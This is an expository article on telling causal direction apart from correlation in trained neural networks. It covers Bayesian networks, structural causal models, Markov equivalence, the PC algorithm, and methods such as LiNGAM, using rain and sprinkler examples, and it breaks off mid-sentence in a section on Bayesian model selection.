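# Identifying causal direction in trained neural networks from observations and interventions

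## Bayesian networks, causal models and three kinds of arrow in a trained network

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from many simple steps, and its numerical settings, the weights, come from training on examples. It computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers between an input and an answer, and anyone with access to the network can record all of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from those numbers how a network arrives at its answers, and they often summarise their findings as a graph, with variables for nodes and arrows between them. Statistical software can fit such a graph to the recordings alone, but a graph with an arrow reversed often fits them just as well. The recordings therefore often don't justify reading an arrow from A to B as "A causes B", though people tend to read it that way.

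Bayesian networks and causal models are easy to confuse because their graphs look the same. A Bayesian network describes how probable each combination of values is, while a causal model also describes what would happen if someone intervened to change one of the values.

### What a Bayesian network describes

Both start from a directed acyclic graph, or DAG: a set of variables and arrows in which no path along the arrows leads back to its own start. The variables that send an arrow into X are the parents of X. A DAG becomes a Bayesian network once every variable has a probability distribution given its parents. The probability of any full set of values is then the product of those pieces:

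P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Statisticians call this the factorisation of the joint distribution. The smallest useful case has two variables, whether it rained in the night and whether the ground is wet in the morning, with an arrow from rain to wet. Three probabilities complete it: P(rain) = 0.2, P(wet | rain) = 0.9 and P(wet | no rain) = 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.18 for rain and wet ground, 0.02 for rain and dry ground, 0.08 for no rain and wet ground, and 0.72 for no rain and dry ground. The ground is therefore wet on 26% of mornings.

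In larger graphs, the missing arrows matter most because they represent conditional independence. A and C are independent given B when learning A does not change the probabilities of C for someone who already knows B. Under a rule called d-separation, the graph implies that A and C are independent given the known variables if those variables block every path between A and C. Whether they block a path depends on how the arrows meet along it.

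In the chain rain → wet ground → slippery path, rain and slipperiness are correlated. But someone who knows that the ground is wet learns nothing more about the path from hearing that it rained, so knowing the middle variable blocks the chain. Knowing the middle variable also blocks a fork, such as wet ground ← rain → wet roof. If the roof gets wet with the same probabilities as the ground, seeing wet ground raises the probability of a wet roof from 0.26 to about 0.65. But someone who already knows whether it rained learns nothing more about the roof from seeing the ground.

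A v-structure, rain → wet ground ← sprinkler, behaves the opposite way. Suppose the sprinkler runs on a tenth of nights whatever the weather and always wets the ground, and that nothing else but rain can wet it. (The earlier numbers still hold if rain without the sprinkler wets the ground eight times in nine.) Rain and the sprinkler are independent, so the path between them starts out blocked. Seeing wet ground opens the path and raises the probability of rain to 0.69. Learning that the sprinkler ran lowers that probability back to 0.2, while learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain certain.

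*Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review of the field's main frameworks, gives the general rule for when a set of variables C blocks a path. It does so if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in C, or a v-structure whose middle variable and all its descendants are outside C. If C blocks every path between A and B, it d-separates them. *Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013), which dates from 1988, proved that the rule is sound, meaning that it never yields a false independence. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013), from the same conference, added that the rule finds every independence that follows from the way the graph was built.

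None of this gives the arrows a causal meaning. Independence is symmetric, and graphs whose arrows point different ways can imply the same independences. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) compares an arrow in a purely probabilistic DAG to a construction line in an architect's plan, which helps with the drawing but corresponds to nothing in the house. Dawid calls the error of treating such an arrow as part of the real world reification, and he thinks it underlies much of the work that extracts causal graphs from observational data. To avoid it, he proposes defining the arrows' meaning separately, in terms of intervention.

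### Seeing wet ground and wetting it

A structural causal model supplies that extra meaning. In place of a probability table, each variable gets an equation that computes it from its parents and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. For the rain example, let U₁ and U₂ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and write 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Rain := 1 if U₁ < 0.2, otherwise 0

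Wet := 1 if U₂ < 0.1 + 0.8 × Rain, otherwise 0

These equations reproduce the earlier probabilities exactly, but they also have a direction. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) explains that the sign := assigns the value of the right side to the left side, so we can't rearrange the line to put Rain on the left as we could with an ordinary equation.

Interventions reveal the direction of the arrows. The notation do(X = x) means that something outside the system sets X to x. To compute the result, we replace the equation for X with X := x and leave every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X. In the factorisation, it removes the factor for X and leaves the other factors as they were, with X set to x.

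If someone looks out in the morning and sees wet ground, the probability that it rained is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. If someone has instead wet the ground with a hose, which is do(Wet = 1), the equation for Wet is removed but the equation for Rain still holds, so the probability of rain is 0.2. Under do(Rain = 1), the ground is wet with probability 0.9. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen say that X has a causal effect on Y if there are two values of X that would give Y different distributions when X is set to them. By that definition, rain affects whether the ground is wet but wet ground does not affect rain, even though the correlation between them is symmetric.

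Two variables can also be correlated when neither affects the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a woman has a potassium deficiency with probability 0.2. The deficiency raises the probability that she eats a banana from 0.1 to 0.9, and separately raises the probability that she gets a migraine from 0.1 to 0.9. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 if she has eaten a banana and about 0.12 if she has not. But if someone else decides whether she eats one, the probability is 0.26 either way.

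All these calculations assume that replacing one equation leaves the others intact, which Wang and colleagues call autonomy. This assumption can fail in medicine. A patient who knows that she is receiving a treatment may change her habits, which would change the equation for her recovery.

### A trained network written as a causal model

Most networks compute in layers. The first layer takes the input and turns it into a list of numbers, the second takes that list and makes another, and so on until the last layer gives the output. An activation is the value of one of these internal units, or of a whole list of them, while the network processes a particular input. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network of three layers like this:

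H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

A network with input X, activations H₁ and H₂ in its two hidden layers, and output Y is a structural causal model with the graph X → H₁ → H₂ → Y. Unusually for such a model, only the input is random. The later variables have no noise terms, so X determines them all. Under the intervention do(H₂ = h), the output becomes f₃(h), where f₃ is the function that computes Y from H₂, while X and H₁ keep their values. Activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces an activation with its value from another run, is an intervention of this kind.

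*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) states that "the compute graph is the causal graph". This makes cause and effect much easier to study in a network than in rain or medicine. The equations can be inspected, no variable is hidden, and an experimenter can overwrite an activation without changing any of the functions, so autonomy holds by construction. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) adds that calling a network a causal model is clarifying but brings nothing formally new, since such models are usually used to predict the results of experiments that nobody can perform.

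Because the input is the only source of randomness, every correlation between activations depends on the distribution of inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats the network and its input distribution together as the causal model. For example, if a network with fixed weights processes weather reports from a desert and then from a rainy coast, the activations that respond to rain and to sprinklers may correlate quite differently.

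Real networks have wider graphs than Asiaee's. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, there is a list of activations at every layer for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, give the rule by which the list at position k develops from one layer to the next:

z(layer l, position k) = z(layer l−1, position k) + attention output + MLP output

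The attention output at position k can depend on the previous layer at position k and at every earlier position. The MLP, a small two-layer network, takes input only from position k. So arrows run from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, never the reverse.

There remains the matter of what to use as the variables. A single unit seldom corresponds to anything a person could name, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a learned unit, that they treat as one variable; its value on an input measures how strongly that direction is present. The commonest tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

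activation ≈ constant + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ

Here the d's are the directions in the dictionary and the s's are their strengths on the current input. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any input. Researchers hope that each direction then stands for something recognisable, such as text about rain.

These variables come from the researcher's tool, though, and don't appear in the network's own equations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs produced apparently interpretable features from transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. A graph of SAE features may therefore connect variables that don't reflect anything the network learned, whichever way its arrows point.

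### Which arrow is at issue

An arrow drawn over a trained network can answer any of three questions, and evidence for one answer may be no evidence for another.

An arrow may mean that one activation affects another in the network's computation. The architecture determines which direction is possible, so no data are needed to establish that an activation in layer 9 cannot affect one in layer 5 within a single pass through the network. But a layer 5 feature may also have no influence on a layer 9 feature that correlates with it, because both may depend separately on the same input (a fork rather than a chain). Two features in the same layer have no arrow between them, however strongly they correlate.

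An arrow may instead show which variable feeds into which in the algorithm that the network carries out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a causal graph that explains the network's computation graph and is much smaller. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm with seven variables. Four are binary inputs, B₁ records whether the first two inputs match, B₂ records whether the last two match, and the output C records whether B₁ and B₂ agree.

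The network that implements the algorithm has thirteen units: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. It represents B₁ by whether the first two hidden units are equal, not by any single unit. These two units compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero, so they are equal exactly when the first two inputs match. The second hidden layer doesn't correspond to anything in the algorithm.

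The arrow B₁ → C is therefore not in the wiring diagram. It belongs to a coarser description, which someone must propose and then test. The theory of causal abstraction defines when such a description is correct. The order of the layers is not enough to identify the algorithm's variables or which of them feed into which others.

The third kind of arrow describes causation in the world that the network has learned about. Suppose a network takes in a report on whether the ground is wet and returns the probability that it rained. Trained well on data that follow the three numbers above, it returns about 0.69 for wet ground and 0.03 for dry. Inside the network, the encoding of wetness comes before the encoding of rain. An experimenter who forces the wetness activation from "dry" to "wet" will see the estimate of rain rise from 0.03 to 0.69, and can rightly conclude that the wetness activation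 affects the rain estimate in the network. In the world, rain makes the ground wet, and wetting the ground does not make it rain. A second network, trained on the same mornings to predict wet ground from rain, would have an internal arrow that matches the world's, but only because rain was its input.

Researchers who treat networks as causal models tend to distinguish causal structure inside the network from causal structure outside it. McGrath and colleagues state that they do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data, and *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* says that the model's causal structure has, a priori, nothing to do with the world's. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists among the field's standard errors explanations that correctly identify what causes what in the model but wrongly imply that the same holds outside it.

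A network might still contain information about the causal arrow in the world, but finding that information would not show that the network uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that one part of an internal state may hold a model of the world while the output depends only on another part. Testing the network's behaviour is a more direct check, at least if the network accepts ordinary sentences. It should put the probability of rain near 0.69 when told that someone found the ground wet, but at 0.2 when told that someone had just hosed the ground down.

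## Why observational data leave arrows undetermined

Observational data are recordings of a system running undisturbed. They show only how often each combination of values occurs, no matter how many recordings there are. Two Bayesian networks that give every combination the same probability therefore fit the data equally well, even if their arrows, read as causes, imply different results from an intervention.

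### Reversing the rain arrow

The rain example is small enough to check by hand. Bayes' rule turns the three numbers of the network rain → wet ground (0.2 for rain, 0.9 for wet ground after rain and 0.1 without it) into the three that a network with the opposite arrow needs:

P(wet) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

P(rain | wet) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

P(rain | dry) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.03

| | Rain → wet | Wet → rain |
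|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet ground | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.26 × 0.69 = 0.18 |
| Rain, dry ground | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.74 × 0.03 = 0.02 |
| No rain, wet ground | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.26 × 0.31 = 0.08 |
| No rain, dry ground | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.74 × 0.97 = 0.72 |
| P(rain) under do(Wet = 1) | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| P(wet) under do(Rain = 1) | 0.9 | 0.26 |

The two networks give the same probabilities in the first four rows, which cover everything that could be recorded on mornings when no one intervened. Their probabilities differ in the last two rows, which depend on reading the arrows as causes. In the first network, hosing the ground leaves the probability of rain at 0.2. In the second, no arrow points into wet ground, so making the ground wet raises the probability of rain as much as seeing it wet does.

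The particular numbers don't matter. Any three numbers for one network convert into three for the other and back again, so a longer record of the same two variables can't favour either. Shachter and Heckerman (2013), in *A Backwards View for Assessment*, point out that the conversion is simply Bayes' theorem. They add that a joint distribution over n variables has n! factorisations, one for each order in which we could list the variables. (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, so four variables have 24.)

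### Skeletons and v-structures

A third variable sometimes helps. Take the chain A → B → C, which could stand for rain → wet ground → slippery path. Applying Bayes' rule to A and B, and then to B and C, gives three ways of writing the same distribution:

P(a) P(b | a) P(c | b) = P(b) P(a | b) P(c | b) = P(c) P(b | c) P(a | b)

The graphs A → B → C, A ← B → C and A ← B ← C all imply that A and C are independent given B, and none implies any other independence. But setting B changes only C in the first graph, both A and C in the second, and only A in the third.

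The v-structure A → B ← C, by contrast, factors the joint distribution into P(a), P(c) and P(b | a, c), and it implies that A and C are independent when we do not condition on B. Rain and slipperiness are not independent, so data on them rule out the v-structure but not the other three graphs.

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, gave the general rule that two DAGs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton (the graph without its arrowheads) and the same v-structures. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) credits the theorem to Frydenberg as well, and shows that equivalent DAGs can represent exactly the same distributions. A DAG's Markov equivalence class is the set of all DAGs equivalent to it.

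The easier half of the theorem is that the independences fix both the skeleton and the v-structures. No set of other variables d-separates two variables joined by an arrow, but if no arrow joins them, the set of all their parents does. So the skeleton joins exactly the pairs that no set separates. Suppose A and C are both joined to B but not to each other. If B is the middle of a chain or fork, every set that separates A from C includes B. If B is the middle of a v-structure, no such set includes B, because conditioning on B opens the path. For the other half, Verma and Pearl showed that when two graphs have the same skeleton and v-structures, every open path in one has a matching open path in the other.

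The condition that A and C are not joined is necessary. When arrows join all three pairs, there are no independences to reveal whether two arrows meet at B, so all six acyclic ways of directing the triangle are equivalent.

### Turning one arrow round in a larger network

In the two-variable network, reversing the arrow changed nothing else. In larger networks it can force new arrows into the graph. The general method is in Shachter's *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (2013), which dates from 1986. We can turn an arrow from I to J round provided that no other directed path leads from I to J, and each of the two variables then inherits the other's parents. If K stands for all the parents of I and J other than I itself, the new probabilities are:

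P(j | K) = sum over i of P(j | parents of J) × P(i | parents of I)

P(i | j, K) = P(j | parents of J) × P(i | parents of I) / P(j | K)

The proviso prevents cycles. If the graph also contained I → M → J, the new arrow J → I would complete a loop.

For example, if we reverse the arrow from rain in rain → wet ground ← sprinkler, rain inherits the sprinkler as a parent, so the graph gains an arrow sprinkler → rain. The new network represents the same distribution, but it needs seven numbers instead of six, and its graph no longer shows that rain and the sprinkler are independent. Shachter warns that repeated transformations can lose information from the graph in this way.

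Some arrows in a DAG can be reversed without changing the conditional independencies it implies. *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (Chickering 2013, originally from 1995) calls an arrow X → Y covered if the parents of Y are X and the parents of X, with no others. It proves that reversing a single arrow gives an equivalent DAG if and only if the arrow is covered.

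Reversing an uncovered arrow X → Y either changes the v-structures or creates a cycle. Suppose first that Y has another parent Z that is not a parent of X. If Z and X are not joined, then X → Y ← Z is a v-structure, and the reversal destroys it. If X points to Z, the reversal creates the cycle X → Z → Y → X. Otherwise, X has a parent W that is not a parent of Y, and the reversal creates a new v-structure, W → X ← Y.

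His main theorem is that covered reversals can turn any graph into any other graph equivalent to it. We can do this by reversing only the arrows on which the two graphs differ, each once, with every graph along the way in the same class. The order matters, as the chain A → B → C shows. Its second arrow is not covered, because B has the parent A and C does not, and reversing it first would give the v-structure A → B ← C. The first arrow is covered, and reversing it gives the fork A ← B → C. B now has no parents, so the arrow to C is covered too, and reversing it gives the backward chain A ← B ← C.

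### The PC algorithm

If the independences fix the skeleton and the v-structures, a program can test for independences and infer the graph from the results. It can't try every graph. Khamseh (2025), in the Edinburgh lecture course *Methods for Causal Inference*, gives 3 to the power n(n − 1)/2 as an upper limit on the number of possible graphs of n variables, since each pair has an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or none. For ten variables, the limit is about 3 × 10²¹.

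The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, avoids most of this work. Suppose the true graph has the arrows rain → wet ground, sprinkler → wet ground and wet ground → slippery path. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* and Khamseh both illustrate the algorithm on a graph of this shape.

The algorithm begins with lines between all six pairs of variables. It first tests each pair without conditioning on any other variable, and deletes the line between rain and the sprinkler because they are independent. Next it tests the remaining pairs given one other variable. Rain and slipperiness are independent given wet ground, and so are the sprinkler and slipperiness, so it deletes those two lines too. The three remaining lines all meet at wet ground. The algorithm only needs to condition on neighbours of the two variables being tested, because a variable's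 parents are always among its neighbours. As it deletes lines, there are fewer sets of neighbours to try.

The algorithm finds v-structures using the sets it recorded when it separated pairs of variables. Rain and the sprinkler are both joined to wet ground but not to each other, and the set that separated them was empty. Because that set did not contain wet ground, both lines must be arrows pointing into wet ground. Rain and slipperiness are also both joined to wet ground, but their separating set contained it, so no v-structure forms.

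The line between wet ground and the slippery path still has no direction. Meek (2013), in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, which also dates from 1995, supplied rules for such lines. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (2012) puts three of them into words:

1. If X → Y, and a line joins Y to Z while X and Z are not joined, draw Y → Z. The opposite arrow would make a new v-structure.
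2. If a line joins X to Y and there is a chain X → Z → Y, draw X → Y. The opposite arrow would make a cycle.
3. If a line joins X to Y, lines also join X to K and to L, both K and L point to Y, and K and L are not joined, draw X → Y. With the opposite arrow, avoiding cycles would require K → X and L → X, which is a new v-structure.

By the first rule, the arrow must run from wet ground to the slippery path, because rain points to wet ground and is not joined to the slippery path. The observations therefore fix every arrow in this example, including the one between rain and wet ground, which data on those two variables alone left undetermined. Observing the sprinkler as well made it possible to determine that arrow without any intervention.

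Often the result is less complete. Replace the slippery path with a wet roof, which rain also causes. The algorithm now finds:

roof — rain → ground ← sprinkler

No rule applies to the line between roof and rain. Rain is the middle of a fork if the arrow runs from rain to roof, and the middle of a chain if it runs from roof to rain. Neither creates a v-structure, so the data can't rule out that a wet roof causes rain. A partly directed graph like this one represents the whole equivalence class. Meek proved that the three rules direct every line that has the same direction throughout the class, so any line still without an arrowhead points one way in some members and the other way in others. He added a fourth rule for cases where background knowledge, such as the order of events in time, already determines some directions.

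### What the algorithm takes for granted

To infer a graph from independences, PC must assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from coincidence or determinism. Without this assumption, an arrow might connect two variables even though they are uncorrelated.

Khamseh gives a medical case. A contraceptive pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. In a linear model, with positive numbers a, b and c:

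Pregnancy := −a × Pill + noise

Thrombosis := b × Pregnancy + c × Pill + separate noise

The total effect of the pill on thrombosis is c − ab. If c happens to equal ab, the two routes cancel and the pill is independent of thrombosis. PC then deletes the line between them in its first round. Because the separating set is empty and so doesn't contain pregnancy, PC then draws pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis, making thrombosis a cause of pregnancy.

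Verma and Pearl report a result of Spirtes and colleagues that, under reasonable assumptions, such spurious independences have probability zero, because a slight change to any of the numbers breaks the cancellation. The argument works best when the numbers have no particular reason to match, but some systems regulate themselves in ways that make them match. A thermostat holds the indoor temperature steady whatever the weather, and Khamseh notes that living bodies regulate themselves similarly. A trained network can also violate faithfulness, because its activations are exact functions of earlier activations.

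Near-cancellation can also cause trouble in practice, because a finite sample can't distinguish a very weak correlation from none. Correlations can be this weak even without cancellation. If A and B have a correlation of 0.1 in a linear chain, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C is only 0.01. That correlation distinguishes the chain from a v-structure, where it would be zero, but it takes around 40,000 cases before it is twice its standard error. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that a single incorrect independence test can affect the entire graph, and that PC's output can depend on the order of the variables in the dataset. The PC-stable variant reduces that dependence by completing all the tests with conditioning sets of one size before deleting any lines.

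PC also assumes that the data include every common cause of two or more variables. If one is missing, the variables it affects are correlated, and the algorithm may connect them directly. Verma and Pearl describe how a missing cause could be detected. If every DAG that fits the data contains the arrow A → B, but B happened before A, a hidden common cause of both would resolve the conflict. A graph over a few chosen features of a neural network can have the same problem, since any feature the researcher left out may affect several of those included.

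### How many graphs remain

An equivalence class can be small or very large. A chain of n variables belongs to a class of n graphs. These graphs have no v-structures, so each has exactly one variable with no arrow pointing into it, and all the arrows lead away from that variable. Any of the n variables can fill this position. A complete graph, in which an arrow joins every pair of variables, has no independences, and each of the n! orderings of the variables gives a different equivalent graph. With ten variables, the chain's class contains 10 graphs and the complete graph's class contains 3,628,800.

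*Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) found fewer than four graphs per class on average, and suggested that a search program might reasonably examine every graph in a class. Schmid and Sly later proved that, if every DAG is equally likely, the expected class size stays below a fixed limit however many variables there are.

*Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) argues that the reassurance depends on that last condition. Nearly all DAGs are dense, with arrows between a large share of their pairs of variables. In such a graph, many variables have two parents with no arrow between them, and these v-structures fix most of the arrows. Jahn and colleagues expect useful causal graphs of real systems to be sparse, and many discovery algorithms work best on sparse graphs.

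For sparse random graphs they proved that the classes grow almost exponentially. If p is the parameter that sets how common arrows are, then with high probability the class has at least

2 to the power (constant × (1/p) / log²(1/p))

members, for values of p between 6/n and a limit that shrinks faster than 1/log n. When each variable has a fixed number of neighbours on average, 1/p grows in proportion to n.

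The proof counts covered arrows. A sparse graph has many variables without parents, and many of these have a child with no other parent. The arrow between the two is covered because neither has any other parents. If k of these arrows share no variables, reversing one leaves the others covered, so each can point either way independently and the class contains at least 2ᵏ graphs.

However, the constant in the proof is so small that the theorem guarantees more than one independent arrow only in graphs with more than two million variables. The theorem therefore describes how classes grow but gives no useful figure for a graph of a few hundred features.

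Relaxing the other assumptions leaves even more candidate graphs. Jahn and colleagues found that if hidden common causes may link any two variables in a random graph, the expected class size grows at least as fast as 2^(cn²), where c is a constant. Equivalent graphs can then also differ in which variables they join, so the data no longer determine the skeleton. If the graph may contain feedback loops, the expected class size is at least exponential in n, and equivalent graphs can differ in which way a loop runs. Jahn and colleagues conclude that narrowing the set of candidates requires stronger assumptions or interventions.

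### Whether simplicity favours the causal graph

A natural response is to choose the simplest network that fits. The earlier example of rain, the sprinkler, wet ground and the slippery path can be specified with eight probabilities. It rains on a quarter of days, and the sprinkler runs on a seventh of days whether or not it rains. The ground is wet with probability 0.98 if both occur, 0.9 with rain alone, 0.8 with the sprinkler alone and 0.01 with neither. The path is slippery with probability 0.75 when the ground is wet and 0.01 when it is dry.

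Now suppose someone has only the resulting table of sixteen joint probabilities and wants to build a network from it. A standard procedure takes the variables in a chosen order. For each new variable, it finds the smallest set of earlier variables that makes the new one independent of the other earlier ones, and draws an arrow to the new variable from each member of that set. With the order rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery, the procedure returns the causal graph. With the order wet, sprinkler, slippery, rain, it returns arrows from wet to sprinkler, slippery and rain, and another from sprinkler to rain.

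Three of those four arrows make no causal sense, but the procedure worked correctly. It only draws arrows from earlier variables to later ones, and rain was last in the list, so it could not draw an arrow from rain to wet ground. Both networks give the same sixteen probabilities, but their predictions differ if someone keeps the ground dry with a tarpaulin. The chance of rain then stays at 0.25 in the causal network and drops to 0.03 in the other.

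The backward network needs nine numbers, though, one more than the causal network. In Shachter's method, reversing rain → wet adds an arrow from the sprinkler to rain, which accounts for the extra number. The arrow sprinkler → wet is then covered, so reversing it adds no more arrows.

Does the ninth number count against the backward network before anyone intervenes? Standard scores for comparing networks imply that it does. One of them, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), is

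log(highest probability the network can give the data) − ½ × (number of parameters) × log(number of cases)

With 1,000 days of data, an extra parameter lowers a graph's score by about 3.5 points. Leaving out a necessary arrow lowers it far more in the long run, because that loss grows in proportion to the number of days. With enough data, then, the highest-scoring graphs have all the arrows they need and no spare ones.

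Shachter and Heckerman give a reason to expect the causal direction to do well here. Heart failure and nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disorder, arise more or less independently. Both make the ankles swell, but only heart failure enlarges the heart, and only nephrotic syndrome makes the urine frothy. The network from diseases to symptoms is simple, but when Shachter and Heckerman reversed it to run from symptoms to diseases, it became "intolerably confusing to assess".

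The objection to preferring the graph with fewer numbers is that the probabilities in the table don't depend on the column names. Suppose we rename wet ground "camping", the sprinkler "swimming", the slippery path "toasting marshmallows" and rain "tired the next day". The backward graph then has camping leading to swimming, toasting marshmallows and tiredness, and swimming leading to tiredness, which is a sensible causal story. The eight-number graph has tiredness and swimming causing camping, which is wrong, but a preference for fewer numbers would still pick it because the probabilities haven't changed.

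The reply is that such a table would hardly ever come from camping trips. Swimming and tiredness are exactly independent in the table as a whole, but among campers, 29% of swimmers are tired, compared with 97% of non-swimmers. Swimming would have to make campers less likely to be tired by exactly enough to offset the fact that swimmers are more often campers. Seven of the nine numbers govern camping, swimming and tiredness (the other two concern only marshmallows). Changing any one of the seven slightly creates a correlation between swimming and tiredness, so the eight-number graph no longer fits. This reply is good, but it relies on the faithfulness assumption again. Counting parameters favours the causal graph only to the extent that independences don't come from coincidence, so it can fail wherever that assumption fails, as it does with thermostats.

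Even when faithfulness holds, preferring simpler graphs can identify only the equivalence class. Chickering proved that equivalent graphs always need the same number of parameters. He showed that one covered reversal leaves the number unchanged, then applied his theorem that such reversals connect the whole class. For example, rain → wet and wet → rain each need three parameters, and the graph with the wet roof needs eight whichever way its undirected line points. The highest probability that equivalent graphs can give any dataset is also the same, so both terms of the BIC are equal for them. Chickering showed that they also score equally on two other common measures, the Akaike information criterion and minimum description length.

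A score that separates equivalent graphs must use something besides fit and the number of parameters. Mascaro and Castelletti (2023) note in *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions* that under common families of distributions, a DAG is identifiable only up to its equivalence class. Some narrower families, such as linear models with non-Gaussian noise, narrow the DAG down further because they restrict the form of the equations as well as the independences.

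## Assumptions that can orient an arrow without an experiment

A restriction on the form of the equations can settle which way an arrow points only if the reversed equations violate it. Linear equations with Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve, don't meet this condition. Writing N(0, v) for Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance v, take

X := N(0, 1)

Y := 0.8X + N(0, 0.36)

Y has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, the same as X, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The best linear prediction of X from Y is 0.8Y. The residual, meaning the part of X that this prediction misses, has variance 0.36 and no correlation with Y. For jointly Gaussian variables, no correlation means independence, so the same data could have come from

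Y := N(0, 1)

X := 0.8Y + N(0, 0.36)

This is the first model with the letters swapped. Several assumptions break this symmetry, though each fails in some cases.

### Noise that is not Gaussian

Suppose we keep the straight line and change only the shape of the noise. Let X be 1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin, and let a second coin decide whether to add or subtract 0.6:

Y := 0.8X ± 0.6

The variances and the correlation are the same as before. Forwards, the residual is 0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability, whatever X is. Backwards, the best straight line is still 0.8Y, but the residual now depends on Y:

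| Y | X | X − 0.8Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 | −0.12 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.84 |
| −0.2 | −1 | −0.84 |
| −1.4 | −1 | 0.12 |

Y determines the residual from a linear regression of X on Y, so the residual can't be noise that is independent of Y. This rules out a linear model with independent noise and an arrow from Y to X.

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), which Shimizu and colleagues published in 2006, uses this idea. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) list its assumptions as linear effects, non-Gaussian noise, faithfulness and no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, the data identify the whole DAG rather than just its equivalence class. With two variables, the test regresses each on the other and checks in which direction the residual is independent of the predictor. With more variables, a version called DirectLiNGAM builds a causal order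 one variable at a time, choosing the variable whose residuals depend least on those already placed.

In simulations by Reisach and colleagues, DirectLiNGAM did well only when the noise was non-Gaussian, as the theory predicts. This restriction matters in practice because a variable that is the sum of many small independent influences tends to be close to Gaussian.

### Curved relations with additive noise

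A nonlinear relationship can reveal the causal direction even when the noise is Gaussian. This is easiest to see with bounded noise. Suppose X varies widely and Y := X³ + noise, where the noise is independent of X and lies between −1 and 1. If Y is 0, X could be anywhere from −1 to 1. If Y is 8, X must be between 1.91 and 2.08. The error in predicting X from Y is therefore much larger near Y = 0 than near Y = 8, so no equation of the form X := g(Y) + noise, with noise independent of Y, could have produced the data.

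Hoyer and colleagues proved that additive-noise models with a nonlinear function are identifiable, apart from some special cases. The test is the same as LiNGAM's, but with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. It fails if the noise is not additive. For example, if the noise in Y grows with X, the residuals can depend on the predictor whichever direction is fitted.

Such methods can do much worse than guessing when their assumptions are false. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (Dhir, Power and van der Wilk, 2024) compares them on collections of variable pairs whose true direction is known, using a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect method scores 100. The additive-noise test scored 90.7 on a collection with additive noise but 25.5 on another. LiNGAM scored 3.3 on one collection, and Dhir and colleagues attribute its poor results to the scarcity of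 linear relations in the data.

Tamim (2026), in *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*, uses the same asymmetry differently. The method trains one neural network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, and takes the direction that trains faster as the causal one. In the causal direction, the network's errors approach noise that is independent of the input. In the other direction, the errors still depend on the input, which slows training. Tamim proves this for additive noise and a nonlinear function that never gives the same output for two different inputs.

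On simulated data, the method was right in 26 of 30 trials when both variables were rescaled to the same variance, but in only 6 of 30 without rescaling. For instance, if X has variance 1, X³ has variance 15, so the forward network starts with much larger errors. The method also fails for functions that give the same output for different inputs, and for linear relations with Gaussian noise. In the opening example, neither network can get its mean squared error below 0.36.

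In the coin-toss example, X can be recovered exactly from Y, so the backward network can reach zero error, while the forward network can't get below 0.36. Training speed would therefore favour the wrong arrow, whereas a test for residual independence finds the right one. The example is linear, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### Bayesian model selection with independent mechanisms

LiNGAM and additive-noise models exclude many distributions outright. Dhir and colleagues instead use models flexible enough to fit any dataset equally well in either direction, and get the direction from the prior, which assigns probabilities to the model's parameters before any data arrive.

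They assume independent causal mechanisms: how the cause arises carries no information about how the effect responds to it. How often it rains, for instance, says nothing about how easily rain wets the ground. So in the model X → Y, the prior for the distribution of X is independent of the prior for the distribution of Y given X. The model for Y → X has the corresponding independence. Each model's score is its marginal likelihood:

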